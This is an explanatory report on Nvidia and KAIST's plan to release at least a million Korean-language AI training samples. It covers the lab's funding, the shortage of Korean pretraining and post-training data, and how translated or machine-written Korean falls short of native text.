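# Nvidia and KAIST's planned release of Korean-language AI training data

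## What have Nvidia and KAIST said they will release?

On 10 November 2026, Kim Hyun-woo, who heads a joint Nvidia-KAIST research lab, told reporters in Seoul that the lab aims to release a large set of Korean-language AI training data in 2027. Nvidia is the American company whose processors most AI developers use. KAIST, the Korea Advanced Institute of Science and Technology, is a public research university based in Daejeon. In the Korea Herald report *Nvidia, KAIST tackle Korean AI's data shortage*, Jie (2026) quotes Kim as saying that the goal is "to create at least 1 million Korean-language data samples" and to make them "publicly available for training". Kim set no release date.

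The lab's head has so far only stated the release to journalists as an aim. The data do not exist yet, and neither partner has published a format, licence or timetable. The year 2027 comes from Jie's account, outside the quotation. The quotation specifies only that there will be at least a million samples in Korean, that the public will have access to them, and that they will be used to train models rather than test them. The lab also intends its training methods to be widely used by Korean developers, though Jie gives no number or date for this. Kim treated the million samples as a first batch and warned that they would not be enough to close the gap with English and Chinese.

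### How developers train a language model

A language model is a program that continues text. Before training, developers split the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. Korean attaches particles and verb endings to its words, so one written word often becomes several tokens. During pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, the model receives a series of tokens and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. An algorithm compares these probabilities with the token that actually followed and adjusts the model's parameters, which are billions of numbers, to make that token slightly more probable. After training on trillions of tokens, the model can write fluently and reproduce much of what its sources contained. Developers call a large general-purpose language model a foundation model because others can adapt it to particular uses.

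Straight after pretraining, a model may be as likely to follow a question with another question as with an answer. Post-training, which comes later and uses smaller, more carefully chosen data, teaches it to follow instructions, reason through problems or use tools such as a search engine. An item in this data might be a question with a good answer, a whole conversation, or a math problem with its solution worked out line by line.

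A training sample is one item of pretraining or post-training data. These differ greatly, and developers tend to count them in different units. In August 2026, South Korea's science ministry released data that five company teams had assembled for a state project to build Korean foundation models. According to *과기정통부, '독파모' 학습 데이터 29종 개방⋯1.56조 토큰 규모* (최, 2026), a report for the Korean news site iNews24, the AI company Upstage had assembled pretraining data with a total volume of one trillion tokens and 500,000 individual items of post-training data.

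Training samples also differ from the questions in an evaluation set, or benchmark, because they change the model, whereas developers use the questions only to test it. Developers try to keep those questions out of training because a model that has already seen the answers can score well without having the skill. A week before Kim spoke, the Korea Electronics Technology Institute (KETI), a state-backed research institute, released four Korean datasets for both developing and evaluating AI. 주 (2026) reported in *KETI, 한국어 AI 키우고 진단하는 데이터셋 4종 공개* that they cover face-to-face conversation, shopping advice, ethics and hallucination, in which a model presents falsehoods as fact. Kim complained that Korea has evaluation sets but too little good training material, and the joint lab's goal accordingly specifies training.

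Many of the million samples will probably be synthetic, meaning generated by a model or a statistical procedure rather than collected from people. Jie reports that the lab will develop techniques for producing realistic documents from limited information, then refine the results to improve accuracy and diversity and reduce duplication. The lab might, for instance, turn a few facts about a fictitious company into a contract or a letter of complaint. Kim has not said that every sample will be made this way, or whether the set will include anything that Koreans wrote for their own purposes.

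### The joint lab and its money

Nvidia and KAIST announced the lab on 23 July 2026, the week South Korea's president, Lee Jae Myung, attended an AI summit in San Francisco. The lab is based at KAIST's Kim Jaechul Graduate School of AI in Seoul, not on the main campus in Daejeon. In its press release, NVIDIA (2026) put the collaboration at $300 million, which it expected to include computing contributions of $50 million a year over an initial five years.

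Computing accounts for $250 million of the $300 million total, at $50 million a year for five years. The other $50 million, an average of $10 million a year, is for everything else. The computing is access to machines in Korea that belong to Nvidia's cloud partners, companies that rent out Nvidia hardware, so most of the total is machine time and not a cash grant. KAIST's side of the announcement has the same terms. *KAIST·엔비디아, 'AI 공동연구소' 설립한다* (김, 2026), a report for the trade paper ETNews, also puts the computing resources at $50 million a year. Neither account includes the partners' method for pricing that time or a breakdown of the other $50 million.

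The lab can use the machine time to generate text and filter it automatically. It would presumably have to use the smaller share to pay Korean readers to check samples by hand, and to cover salaries and anything else it needs to buy.

The partners plan to fund at least ten KAIST researchers annually and to offer each of them an internship at Nvidia. Over five years, that wording could mean ten people funded throughout or fifty funded for one year each. Nvidia also plans to hire Korean researchers full-time. By November it had begun recruiting and expected the first hires by the end of the year, according to EconoTimes, in *Nvidia-KAIST Lab Sets 2027 Goal for Korean AI Training Data* (2026), a summary of the Korea Herald report.

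Kim came to the post from Nvidia. The profile page *Hyunwoo Kim*, from the Computation & Cognition Lab, uses the spelling under which he publishes. It lists a first degree in psychology and computer science at Yonsei University and a doctorate in computer science at Seoul National University under Gunhee Kim. It then lists a research post at the Allen Institute for AI in the United States, followed by a postdoctoral position at Nvidia with Yejin Choi, a leading researcher on language and common-sense reasoning. According to the July announcement, he was to join KAIST in August 2026, and he is now an assistant professor there. As head of the joint lab, he sets its research direction and oversees the work that KAIST's researchers do with Nvidia's research organisation abroad. He also has his own research group at KAIST, the Computation & Cognition Lab, which is separate from the joint lab.

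Whether the joint lab is a first depends on how the claim is worded. On its blog, Nvidia called it the first joint AI lab between a Korean university and any global technology company. But KAIST had signed a memorandum on 30 April 2024 with Naver Cloud, the cloud arm of Korea's largest search company, to set up a joint AI research centre that also carried Intel's name, according to asiae.co.kr's *Naver, Intel, and KAIST AI Joint Research Center Establishment MOU* (2024). Nvidia's description is correct only if a three-way centre that includes a Korean company does not count. Jie makes the narrower and safer claim that the lab is the first joint AI research lab in Asia between Nvidia and a university.

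Separately from the lab, Nvidia is planning a technology centre with KAIST's mechanical engineering department for physical AI, the kind that controls robots and other machines, and another centre with Seoul National University. Nobody has connected either centre with the million samples.

### From Korean models to Korean data

The July press release described a lab for agentic AI, meaning systems that use software tools to carry out tasks in several steps. It listed developing models optimised for the Korean language and Korean uses as one of the lab's priorities, with the help of Nemotron, Nvidia's family of openly released models and datasets. It set no target for data and did not mention a Korean dataset.

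The July announcement presented AI agents as the lab's purpose, but by November the lab had put Korean-language data first. Jie reports that it will concentrate on producing better Korean datasets and on improving how existing models learn from them, rather than develop another foundation model. Nemotron will support the research, but Kim wants the results to be useful to developers of other models too. Once the lab has built its base of Korean-language data, it plans to move on to industry-specific datasets and agentic AI, according to the EconoTimes summary, but neither step has a date.

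This is not necessarily a reversal. A team can optimise a model for Korean by training an existing one, such as a Nemotron model, further on Korean text, and it needs that text first. The July release never promised a foundation model built from scratch. Still, the November statement gives no reason to expect a Korean model from Nvidia and KAIST, though some readers may have taken the July release to mean that one was coming soon.

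Kim says Korea has spent heavily on models and computing infrastructure but has paid less attention to training data. Several Korean groups are already building foundation models, including Naver Cloud, SK Telecom and LG AI Research, which are among the five teams in the state project. The new emphasis on data also fits Kim's own research. The website of Kim's group, the Computation & Cognition Lab, lists learning through data synthesis and selection among its interests. The joint lab's programme probably came to reflect those interests after Kim arrived as its head, though Kim has not said so.

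Nvidia also has a route to Korean data through Naver Cloud, a Korean member of the coalition that Nvidia formed to develop open models with outside partners. Jonathan Cohen, Nvidia's vice-president for applied research, described the work with Naver Cloud at an Nvidia conference in Seoul on 9 November, the day before Kim spoke. 권 (2026) reported in *엔비디아 부사장 "네이버와 한국 특화 AI 개발"…네모트론 협력 확대* that Naver Cloud shares pretraining and post-training data within the coalition and builds its HyperCLOVA X model using Nemotron's training techniques and its own data. None of the November reports links that exchange to the joint lab, so there is no basis for counting Naver's data towards the million samples or assuming that the lab can use them.

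### What is still unknown

Nobody has yet said what counts as a sample. The science ministry's August release shows how little a count of items conveys by itself. It contained about 35.44 million items and 1.56 trillion tokens, an average of some 44,000 tokens an item, roughly the length of a short book. Few of the items can have been nearly that long. Naver Cloud alone had prepared 15.5 million texts based on video clips and 12 million spoken questions and answers, while Upstage's trillion tokens of pretraining text must account for much of the volume. The joint lab could meet the goal as Kim worded it with either a million exchanges of 200 tokens each (200 million tokens) or a million documents of 5,000 tokens each (5 billion tokens).

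It is also unclear whether the samples are meant for pretraining or post-training, which affects how large a release of a million samples would be. A million post-training samples would be twice as many as Upstage's, while a million pretraining documents, even at 5,000 tokens each, would equal only half a percent of Upstage's pretraining text. Jie's mention of realistic documents is weak evidence for pretraining, since a developer can also turn documents into questions and answers for post-training. The reports don't cover the data's subject matter. If data for particular industries come in a later step, the first release may focus on general content, such as everyday and official Korean, rather than fields such as shipbuilding or semiconductor manufacturing, though this is a guess based on the order of the steps.

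A "publicly available" dataset can still have a licence that forbids commercial use. *Privasis* (2026), a synthetic dataset of over a million records, is restricted to non-commercial research and evaluation, so a company could not lawfully train a product on it. Kim wants Korean developers to use the lab's data widely, which would be a reason for looser terms, but he has not announced any.

The choice of generating model could also limit what the lab can release. Some AI companies forbid customers to use a model's output to train competing models, so a lab that generated its samples with such a model might not be free to share them with everyone. Nemotron would be the obvious choice for a lab backed by Nvidia, but the reports say only that Nemotron will support the research. That could mean it will write the samples or filter them, or that the lab will train it on them to see whether they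 help.

The lab has not settled its industry partnerships or intellectual property terms, according to EconoTimes. Partners could affect what the samples contain, since companies hold manuals, customer enquiries and other working documents that rarely reach the public web. The intellectual property terms will presumably determine whether Nvidia, KAIST or both own the lab's datasets and methods and can license them.

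## How scarce is Korean text for training AI?

Korean developers' technical reports largely support Kim's complaint, reported by Jie, that good training material is scarcer in Korean than in English and Chinese. However, the shortage varies greatly by type of data. The biggest companies can collect more than a trillion tokens of Korean web text, but much less is available to anyone else. Korean examples of worked reasoning and tool use are so rare that the companies have had to make their own.

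### Raw text

Korean makes up only 0.8% of indexed web content, according to a figure from the survey firm W3Techs cited in Upstage's *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026). The report also ranks Korean 17th by size in FineWeb 2, a large open collection of web text in many languages. Korean's share was even smaller in the training data for OpenAI's GPT-3, an early large language model. It accounted for under 0.02% of the characters, according to *What Changes Can Large-scale Language Models Bring?* (2021), which describes Naver's first large Korean model.

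The gap with Chinese is harder to measure. Upstage describes English and Chinese as the only languages with both mature data and several leading open models. NAVER Cloud's *HyperCLOVA X THINK Technical Report* (2025) likewise describes resources in those two languages as extensive and good Korean text as "markedly underrepresented". Neither company supports its judgement with a count of Chinese text.

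SK Telecom's *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) gives the size of the company's English and Korean web collections before and after filtering. SK Telecom started with 9.1 trillion tokens of English and 1.37 trillion of Korean, a ratio of 6.6 to 1. For the longest stage of pretraining, it selected 3.68 trillion of the English tokens (40%) and 1.12 trillion of the Korean ones (82%), which narrowed the ratio to 3.3 to 1. If it had kept only 40% of the Korean text too, it would have had about 0.55 trillion Korean tokens, half as many.

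SK Telecom scored pages for educational value and set a separate threshold for each subject. It does not explain why so much more of the Korean text passed. The two collections may have been filtered differently beforehand. But a developer with plenty of English text can discard the weaker pages, while one that wants a substantial share of Korean probably has to keep most of what it finds.

The ratio also depends on the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. SK Telecom's produces unusually few tokens for Korean. In tests for the company's earlier *A.X K1 Technical Report* (2026), it split an average sample of general Korean text into 527 tokens, compared with 812 for one of OpenAI's tokenizers. The difference was much smaller for English, with 792 tokens for SK Telecom's and 769 for OpenAI's. A.X K2 uses the same SK Telecom tokenizer, so OpenAI's would split A.X K2's two web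 collections into roughly 8.8 trillion English tokens and 2.1 trillion Korean ones, a ratio of about 4 to 1. With either tokenizer, the gap between the amounts of English and Korean text one large company could gather is much smaller than Korean's 0.8% share of the web suggests.

SK Telecom had about 16.2 trillion tokens to choose from, including code and other material, but only enough computing time to pretrain on 8.2 trillion. The Korea Times (2026) reported in January that Lee Jin-sik, who leads the lab behind LG AI Research's K-EXAONE model, said the team had used only about half of its available training data because of limits on time and infrastructure. But neither company gave a separate figure for unused Korean text in these statements, and SK Telecom had only 0.25 trillion tokens of its Korean web collection left after making its main selection.

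### Text that others can use

Most of SK Telecom's English web text came from Nemotron-CC, which Nvidia has released publicly. For Korean, the company had to crawl the web itself, using software to download pages in bulk. The *Motif 2.6B Technical Report* (2025), about another Korean model, says its developers built their own Korean corpus because good Korean datasets were lacking. A year later, about 70% of the 12.5 trillion tokens behind *Motif 3* (2026) came from Nvidia's open pretraining data. Nvidia's collections help less with Korean, which shares one of 19 categories with ten other languages in the pretraining data for *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026).

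Naver's own services hold some of the best Korean text. NAVER Cloud ran samples of web pages, blog posts and posts from "cafes" (online communities) through a basic filter and a stricter one. Of every 10,000 open-web pages, 449 passed the basic filter and 27 passed the stricter one. The figures were 5,774 and 1,984 for blog posts, and 3,153 and 235 for cafe posts. A blog post was about 73 times as likely as a web page to pass the stricter filter. NAVER Cloud adapted its thresholds to each type of source, so the comparison is not exact, but that is unlikely to explain so large a difference.

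The corpus for Naver's 2021 model was also large, at 562 billion tokens. It included 274 billion from blogs, 83 billion from cafes, 74 billion from news and 27 billion from a question-and-answer site. Modu, a public collection of Korean corpora, supplied 6 billion, or about 1%.

Several things keep text of this kind out of open datasets. Many forums show their posts only to members, so crawlers can't collect them. Bloggers normally own the copyright in their posts, and publishers in their news articles, so a portal that can process the text on its own servers may still have no right to republish it. NAVER Cloud paraphrases some source material to remove traces of copyrighted wording before using it to generate data. Privacy is also a problem. SK Telecom replaces email addresses and phone numbers in its own collections with placeholders, but a forum post can identify its writer in other ways.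 Naver also has a commercial reason to withhold text that competing model developers lack.

### The open datasets

The government runs a portal for AI training data called AI Hub. *Efficient and Effective Vocabulary Expansion Towards Multilingual Large Language Models* (2024) describes a dataset that one team built from public sources, including Korean web pages and AI Hub's parallel texts, which pair sentences with their translations. The team removed documents that contained few of the new Korean tokens it wanted to teach its models, which left 3.2 million documents totaling 6.7 gigabytes, or 1.6 billion tokens. SK Telecom's Korean crawl is several hundred times larger.

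Researchers have also published collections of labelled examples for particular tasks. *KOMBO* (2026), a paper on representing Korean characters, uses several for training and testing. KorQuAD has 66,181 questions about 10,645 passages and follows the design of an English reading test. KorNLI has 942,854 training items derived from English datasets, which is close to the joint lab's target. But each item shows only whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, so these items would do little to help a chatbot write a business letter.

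Community datasets are usually smaller. *Naver-News-KO* (2026) describes a dataset of 27,400 news articles with summaries, which its creator collected from Naver News over ten days in July 2022. Three-quarters of the articles are about the economy and the rest are about technology and science. Developers were downloading the dataset about 33,000 times a month in May 2026, though automated downloads may inflate that figure. Its quality is modest. A small Korean model trained on it scores 56.6 on a measure of word overlap with the reference summaries, while simply copying the first three sentences of each article scores 55.1, so by that measure the model learns little beyond copying the opening. The dataset had been online for more than three years before the 2026 paper clarified its licensing and intended uses.

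KORMo, an open Korean-English model project, has published a bilingual set of instructions and responses. The largest addition is the science ministry's August 2026 release of 1.56 trillion tokens from the state project. If most of that text is Korean, the release is comparable in size to SK Telecom's crawl, and shareable raw text is much less scarce than it was when Upstage and SK Telecom published their January reports.

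### Instructions, worked reasoning and tool use

The worst shortage is in post-training data, especially records of models reasoning through problems and using tools. SK Telecom published counts of the samples it used to post-train A.X K1, its previous model. Some samples include written-out reasoning, while others give the answer without it.

| Type of sample | English | Korean |
|---|---:|---:|
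| Science and knowledge, with reasoning | 1,049,000 | 1,054,000 |
| Mathematics, with reasoning | 555,000 | 441,000 |
| Code, with reasoning | 625,000 | 270,000 |
| Tool use, with reasoning | 329,000 | 22,000 |
| Tool use, direct answers | 256,000 | 107,000 |
| Science and knowledge, direct answers | 376,000 | 29,000 |
| Code, direct answers | 250,000 | 1,000 |
| All types, including those not listed | 4,778,000 | 2,728,000 |

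For tool use with reasoning, SK Telecom had 15 English samples for every Korean one. In science, the company's own work made the numbers about equal. The *A.X K1 Technical Report* attributes most of the English direct-answer samples to open-source collections and all of the Korean ones to in-house work. Because of the "scarcity of high-quality Korean reasoning resources", staff annotated material such as mathematics competitions and qualification exams, and the company generated more samples by translating from other languages and using open models. SK Telecom put together 2.7 million Korean post-training samples for its own use, and a public set of one million would be more than a third of that size.

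A.X K2's pretraining mix points the same way. Korean made up 14.3% of the data in a stage devoted to advanced knowledge and reasoning. SK Telecom then extended the model to longer texts, adding a large amount of worked reasoning, agent data and long documents, and the Korean share fell to 7.1%. The published percentages make it possible to estimate how much of the added material was Korean:

- Web text fell from 25.8% of the mix to 12.4%, so the older material shrank to about 48% of the new mix. The shares of Japanese, Spanish and Chinese fell in almost the same proportion, which suggests that the older material kept its balance of languages.
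- On its own, that older material would have left Korean at 6.9% of the new mix (14.3% × 0.48).
- The actual share was 7.1%, so the added material, which made up the other 52% of the mix, contributed only about 0.2 percentage points of Korean.

By this estimate, about 0.3% of the added data was Korean and nearly all the rest was English. SK Telecom may have used mostly English partly because it believed reasoning skills carry over between languages. Scarcity probably played a part too, since the company complained about Korean reasoning data.

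Tool-use data are scarce in any language because people rarely publish step-by-step records of tasks such as looking up train times and booking a ticket. LG AI Research's *K-EXAONE Technical Report* (2026) calls it costly and inefficient to collect or build real environments for such tasks. LG instead used language models to create artificial environments, then discarded unrealistic and unsolvable cases, which left hundreds of tasks. Upstage simulated 161,608 tool-use samples totaling 1.3 billion tokens. Other developers have already published such data in English. A public Korean set would therefore probably add most if it focused on reasoning and tool use, though Kim has not said that it will.

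### Evaluation sets

Kim's point about evaluation sets holds up well for knowledge and language. SK Telecom tested A.X K2 on KMMLU-Pro (questions from national professional qualification exams), CLIcK (Korean culture and language) and KoBALT (linguistic knowledge). These tests are good enough to show Korean developers where their models trail. *K EXAONE 2.0 750B A37B*, LG AI Research's model card for the successor to K-EXAONE, reports a KMMLU-Pro score of 69.1 for the model, against 77.4 for Qwen3.5 and 80.5 for DeepSeek's V4 Pro, both Chinese models. Chinese companies presumably have no better access to Korean text than LG does, so a lack of Korean data cannot be the only reason for the difference.

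There are fewer Korean tests for reasoning and tool use. SK Telecom tested A.X K1's mathematics in Korean with a translated American competition alongside Korean material, and its only tool-use test was in English. *K-BrowseComp* (2026), a test for agents that search the web in Korean contexts, appeared only in June 2026. Developers of Korean agents therefore have few tests for checking whether new training data has helped.

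### How developers make up the shortfall

Korean developers vary in how much they disclose about their pretraining data. The Korean share for A.X K2 below is an estimate that weights the Korean percentage in each stage by that stage's token count.

| Model | Developer | Report | Pretraining tokens | Korean share |
|---|---|---|---:|---|
| HyperCLOVA X THINK | Naver | June 2025 | about 7 trillion | not stated |
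| K-EXAONE | LG | January 2026 | 11 trillion | not stated |
| Solar Open | Upstage | January 2026 | 19.7 trillion | 5.6%, general text only |
| A.X K2 | SK Telecom | August 2026 | 8.2 trillion | about 15% |

Upstage and SK Telecom used similar amounts of Korean, 1.1 trillion and about 1.2 trillion tokens, despite the difference in percentages. Upstage's figure leaves out Korean text on finance, law and medicine, which it counts separately. Naver's 2021 corpus was almost entirely Korean and held a little over half a trillion tokens. Corpora have since grown as much as 35-fold, while the largest disclosed amounts of Korean have only about doubled. The companies count tokens differently, but the figures suggest that Korean developers can now add English text much faster than Korean text. The *HyperCLOVA X Technical Report* (2024) still put the Korean share of Naver's training data at about a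 third.

All four companies use synthetic data to make up some of the difference. Upstage generated 4.5 trillion tokens across its languages and subjects, using its own Solar Pro 2 and other open models whose licences allowed it. Synthetic text rose from 10% of the data early in pretraining to 64% in a later phase. Upstage then reserved 0.5 trillion tokens of its final phase for Korean material hand-curated by its staff. In a further stage of 1.15 trillion tokens, meant to improve reasoning, about half the data was Korean, whereas SK Telecom's Korean share fell at a comparable point. Upstage could keep Korean at half because it used synthetic data for about 80% of that stage.

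NAVER Cloud generates Korean text in fields where original material is especially sparse, including education, law and history. It rewrites existing documents or expands short prompts into new ones, then applies the same filters it uses for web pages, with extra checks for repetitive templates and machine-like phrasing. SK Telecom used a small model to rephrase Korean web pages and trained another to extract text from PDFs, which hold books and reports that ordinary web crawls handle badly. LG generated text to spread specialised knowledge from one language to others. It also obtained public and institutional data from the state's Korea Data Industry Promotion Agency and turned them into translation exercises and questions about documents.

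The companies have lately shifted their attention from the volume of data to its quality. When LG introduced K-EXAONE 2.0 in July, it named better data quality among its next steps, according to The Korea Times (2026). LG, SK Telecom and Upstage discussed their priorities at Nvidia's Seoul conference on 9 November. 한 (2026) reported in *韓 독파모 개발사 한자리에…"K-AI 경쟁력 높이려면 기술 협력 필수"* that LG was concentrating on the quality of its fine-tuning data, the examples of good answers that a model learns to imitate in post-training. Upstage was expanding reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out answers and is rewarded for good ones. This reduces the need for example answers, but a developer still needs suitable questions and a way to score the attempts.

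SK Telecom used Nvidia software to remove duplicate documents from about 10 terabytes of pretraining data, which cut the work from two or three weeks to about three days. Faster processing makes a large collection easier to clean, but it adds no new Korean text.

Cho Hyun-jik of LG told the same session that companies hold back some technical experience because it affects their competitiveness. Cho wanted them to share experimental results more fully in technical reports, and Song In-seo of Upstage suggested larger, open joint projects. 한 does not report that either of them asked for a shared Korean training set.

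## What is lost when Korean data are translated or written by a machine?

According to Jie, Kim said that existing Korean training datasets often rely on translated text and that AI-generated Korean can contain unnatural expressions. Linguists call wording that shows a text is a translation, even where the grammar is correct, translationese. Kunz (2026), in *Dialects of Translationese Shape Language Model Learning*, traces the term to Martin Gellerstam, who applied it in 1986 to Swedish novels translated from English.

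Korean developers translate English training data because there is much more of it than Korean data. *InstaTrans* (2024), for instance, describes translating into Korean parts of OpenOrca and Flan v2, two large English collections of instructions and answers.

### What goes wrong between English and Korean

Korean verb endings mark speech levels, which speakers choose to suit the listener. "It's raining" is *biga wa* (비가 와) to a friend, *biga wayo* (비가 와요) to most adults and *biga omnida* (비가 옵니다) in a news bulletin. Korean also has honorifics, which show respect for the person a sentence is about, who need not be the listener. The verb "eat" is *meokda* (먹다) for a child but *deusida* (드시다) for a grandmother. The English question "Have you eaten?" doesn't indicate which speech level to use or whether to use an honorific. A dataset of isolated questions may provide no context either, so a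 translation program may use one level for everything or change level halfway through an answer.

Koreans notice at once when a machine uses the wrong speech level. Hugging Face's *How to Ground a Korean AI Agent in Real Demographics* (2026), an article promoting Nvidia's earlier Korean dataset, gives the example of an AI agent that addresses a 60-year-old patient in *banmal*, the casual speech people use with friends and children. Language models are unreliable at spotting these mistakes. In tests for *LoCar* (2026), an evaluation of in-car assistants, models acting as judges confused the *wayo* and *omnida* levels. When the researchers added a simple check of sentence endings, agreement with human judges on honorifics rose from 0.69 to 0.94.

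Subjects and pronouns cause a different problem, because Korean speakers leave them out when the context makes them clear. "I love you" is usually just *saranghae* (사랑해), the verb "love". The word-for-word version, *naneun dangsineul saranghae* (나는 당신을 사랑해), is grammatical but includes two pronouns that most speakers would drop. *Dangsin*, the dictionary equivalent of "you", is common between spouses and in advertisements but can sound hostile to a stranger. *Geunyeo* (그녀), "she", is used mainly in written Korean. In conversation, people use names, job titles or family terms instead.

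Korean particles show the role of each noun, and some also convey what English speakers convey by stressing a word. If someone asks who came, the answer is *Minsuga wasseoyo* (민수가 왔어요), "Minsu came". With a different particle, *Minsuneun wasseoyo* (민수는 왔어요) suggests that Minsu came but others may not have. Both are "Minsu came" in English, so someone translating into Korean can easily pick the wrong one. Korean also puts the verb last and places descriptions before the noun, however long they are. An English sentence with several "which" clauses can therefore become a Korean one in which the reader waits a long time for the noun.

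Some faults come from translating English phrases word for word. A literal translator may turn "The book was written by Minsu" into *chaegeun Minsue uihae sseuyeojyeotda* (책은 민수에 의해 쓰여졌다), which marks the passive twice. Most people would write *chaegeun Minsuga sseotda* (책은 민수가 썼다), "the book, Minsu wrote". "Have a meeting" becomes *hoeuireul gajida* (회의를 가지다), literally "possess a meeting", though *hoeuihada* (회의하다), "to meet", is enough. Koreans have borrowed some of these phrases, so not every reader finds them foreign.

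The instruction below combines several of these faults. It is an invented illustration, not an item from a dataset.

| Version | Text |
|---|---|
| English | I'm planning my grandmother's birthday party. Write her a short message asking what she would like to eat. |
| Literal Korean | 나는 나의 할머니의 생일 파티를 계획하고 있습니다. 그녀가 무엇을 먹고 싶어 하는지 묻는 짧은 메시지를 그녀에게 쓰세요. |
| Romanised | *Naneun naui halmeoniui saengil patireul gyehoekhago itseumnida. Geunyeoga mueoseul meokgo sipeo haneunji munneun jjalbeun mesijireul geunyeoege sseuseyo.* |
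| Natural Korean | 할머니 생신 잔치를 준비하고 있어요. 뭐 드시고 싶으신지 여쭤보는 짧은 문자를 써 주세요. |
| Romanised | *Halmeoni saengsin janchireul junbihago isseoyo. Mwo deusigo sipeusinji yeojjwoboneun jjalbeun munjareul sseo juseyo.* |

The literal version keeps all four English pronouns, and the natural one has none. It also calls the grandmother "she", which is cold, and uses the ordinary words for "birthday", "eat" and "ask", where the natural version uses the respectful *saengsin*, *deusida* and *yeojjwoboda*. A good current translation model would probably avoid most of these faults. But training a model on many examples like the literal one would give it little of the vocabulary it needs for writing to a grandmother.

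### Korean that a model writes directly

Generating text directly in Korean avoids translation, but the result still differs from what people write. *Beyond Surface Cues* (Kim and Lee, 2026), a Korea University study unconnected with the joint lab, compared student essays, newspaper editorials and paper abstracts with versions that five language models had written or revised. In one case, a person had written *geunde seoro maeumeul al giri eopseoyo* (근데 서로 마음을 알 길이 없어요), roughly "but there's no way to know how the other feels". OpenAI's GPT-4o changed this to *geureona maeumeul al su eopseumnida* (그러나 마음을 알 수 없습니다), "however, it is impossible to know feelings". The model replaced the conversational "but" with a "however" typical of writing, dropped "each other" and made the sentence ending more formal.

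Kim and Lee describe this as part of a pattern in which models often collapse Korean's speech levels into one formal register, repeat the same sentence endings, vary sentence length less and underuse the rarer particles and verb endings. *Detecting and Guiding LLM-Generated Korean Poetry with Interpretable Form-level Features* (2026) also cites research showing that model-written Korean tends to be explicit and leave little to context. Translators make much the same mistake when they add unnecessary pronouns.

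A program can detect the differences, but they vary with the type of text. Kim and Lee built a detector from 47 features of Korean and measured how often it would rank a machine's text as more machine-like than a person's. Guessing would give 50%. For text that models had written from scratch, the detector reached 99.6% on editorials and 91.2% on essays, but only 74.0% on paper abstracts, which follow rigid conventions whoever writes them. The joint lab may therefore find it easier to generate convincing official forms than personal letters. Detectable text is not necessarily bad for training, since one of the detector's clues is that models make fewer spelling mistakes than people.

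These habits may be appearing even in text by Korean authors. *An LLM-Associated Register Shift in Korean Journal Abstracts* (2026) tracked words that language models use unusually often. The share of real abstracts containing *sisahada* (시사하다), "to suggest or imply", rose from 5% in 2019 to 22% in 2026. The word appeared in 19% of abstracts drafted by a recent OpenAI model, compared with 9% of the 2019 abstracts paired with them. Academic writing also changes for other reasons, but a developer who collects Korean web pages from 2026 can no longer assume that people wrote them unaided.

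### Fluent Korean about America

Text translated into flawless Korean can still describe life in another country. An American question about renting a flat will not mention *jeonse*, the Korean arrangement in which a tenant pays a very large deposit instead of monthly rent. In translated American stories, the school year starts in autumn rather than March, as in Korea, and families gather for Thanksgiving rather than the harvest festival of Chuseok. Editing the sentences to sound more natural would not correct these details.

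In an example from Hugging Face's article, an agent with no Korean context is asked in Korean when to get a flu shot and refers to guidance from the CDC, the American public health agency. A useful answer would mention the local *bogeonso* (보건소), or public health centre, and the national vaccination programme. The article is promotional and the exchange looks like an illustration rather than a test result, but the error is plausible. A model that writes Korean directly can also make it if most of what it learned about clinics came from English pages.

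### Native and translated training data compared

The most informative experiment covered Spanish, Russian and Chinese, but not Korean. In *Is It Good Data for Multilingual Instruction Tuning*, Chen, Yu and colleagues (2024) trained eight base models on instructions in each language separately. Native speakers had written one set of instructions from scratch for Aya, a volunteer project. For comparison, the researchers translated the same number of English Aya examples with Google Translate and with Cohere's Command R model. Spanish and Chinese each had nearly 4,000 examples, but Russian had only 423.

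The table gives averages, calculated from the published scores, for the four models with 7 billion or more parameters. The "translated" column averages the results for the two translators.

| Test | Where the questions came from | Trained on native data | Trained on translated data |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| CMMLU, multiple choice | written in Chinese | 58.0 | 55.5 |
| TyDi QA, answers from a text | written in Russian | 33.3 | 30.7 |
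| XQuAD, answers from a text | translated from English | 29.8 | 21.6 |
| MGSM, school mathematics | translated from English | 33.9 | 33.5 |
| MMLU, multiple choice | translated from English | 49.2 | 48.3 |

Native data helped on both tests written by native speakers. It made almost no difference on translated mathematics and multiple-choice tests. XQuAD, also translated, was the exception and showed the widest gap of all, probably because the model has to word the answer itself rather than choose a letter or calculate a number. On open-ended questions, native data did much better when GPT-4 Turbo judged answers to translated questions, but the difference was small or absent in most other combinations of judge and questions.

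A developer who trains a model on translations and tests it on translated multiple-choice questions could thus conclude that nothing has been lost. Better translation of the test would not solve this. Chen and colleagues found very similar scores on a professional human translation of MMLU and a machine translation. Korean developers need tests written by Koreans that require full answers. *KITE* (2025) supplies some, with 100 instructions written from scratch on matters such as switching between polite and casual speech.

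Chen and colleagues also tried to separate the effects of translation errors from those of missing Chinese content. They translated the native Chinese instructions into English and back, which kept the Chinese subject matter but added two rounds of translation errors. After training on this data, the same four models averaged 56.9 on CMMLU, 1.1 points lower than with native data but 1.4 points higher than with data translated from English. Missing Chinese content therefore accounted for a little over half of the loss on that test. Russian results were less consistent, perhaps because the training set was small.

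Some of the loss was avoidable. A much lower learning rate, which makes each training step change the model less, nearly eliminated the CMMLU gap, and training on eight languages at once narrowed it. Neither change reliably closed the gap on XQuAD, and the lower learning rate made some models much worse at TyDi QA.

That experiment used a few thousand post-training examples. Kunz tested pretraining by training small models on up to a gigabyte of English, either native or translated from one of 24 other languages. No model trained on translations predicted native English as well as the native-trained model. In a test of choosing between grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, the native-trained model was right about 75% of the time with a gigabyte of training text, compared with 74% for text translated from Swedish and 69% from Javanese. With a tenth as much text there was no consistent difference,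 so a small trial could miss the effect.

Better translation was associated with better prediction of native English but not with better grammar. Grammar depended on how closely the source language's sentence structure resembled that of English. Korean was not among the 24 languages, and Kunz studied only translation into English, which is usually easier for machines than translation out of it. But if the pattern holds in the other direction, English is a poor source for teaching Korean grammar. Japanese might be a better one, because it also puts the verb last and uses particles and honorifics.

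In *Pushing on Multilingual Reasoning Models with Language-Mixed Chain-of-Thought*, Son, Yang and colleagues (2025) collected 5.79 million questions from Korean websites because they had observed that models trained on translations handled colloquial Korean poorly. They kept the typos, abbreviations and internet slang because real users write that way. They also translated competition-level problems from OpenThought, an English collection. A language model, Qwen3-32B, wrote the answers to both the Korean and the translated questions.

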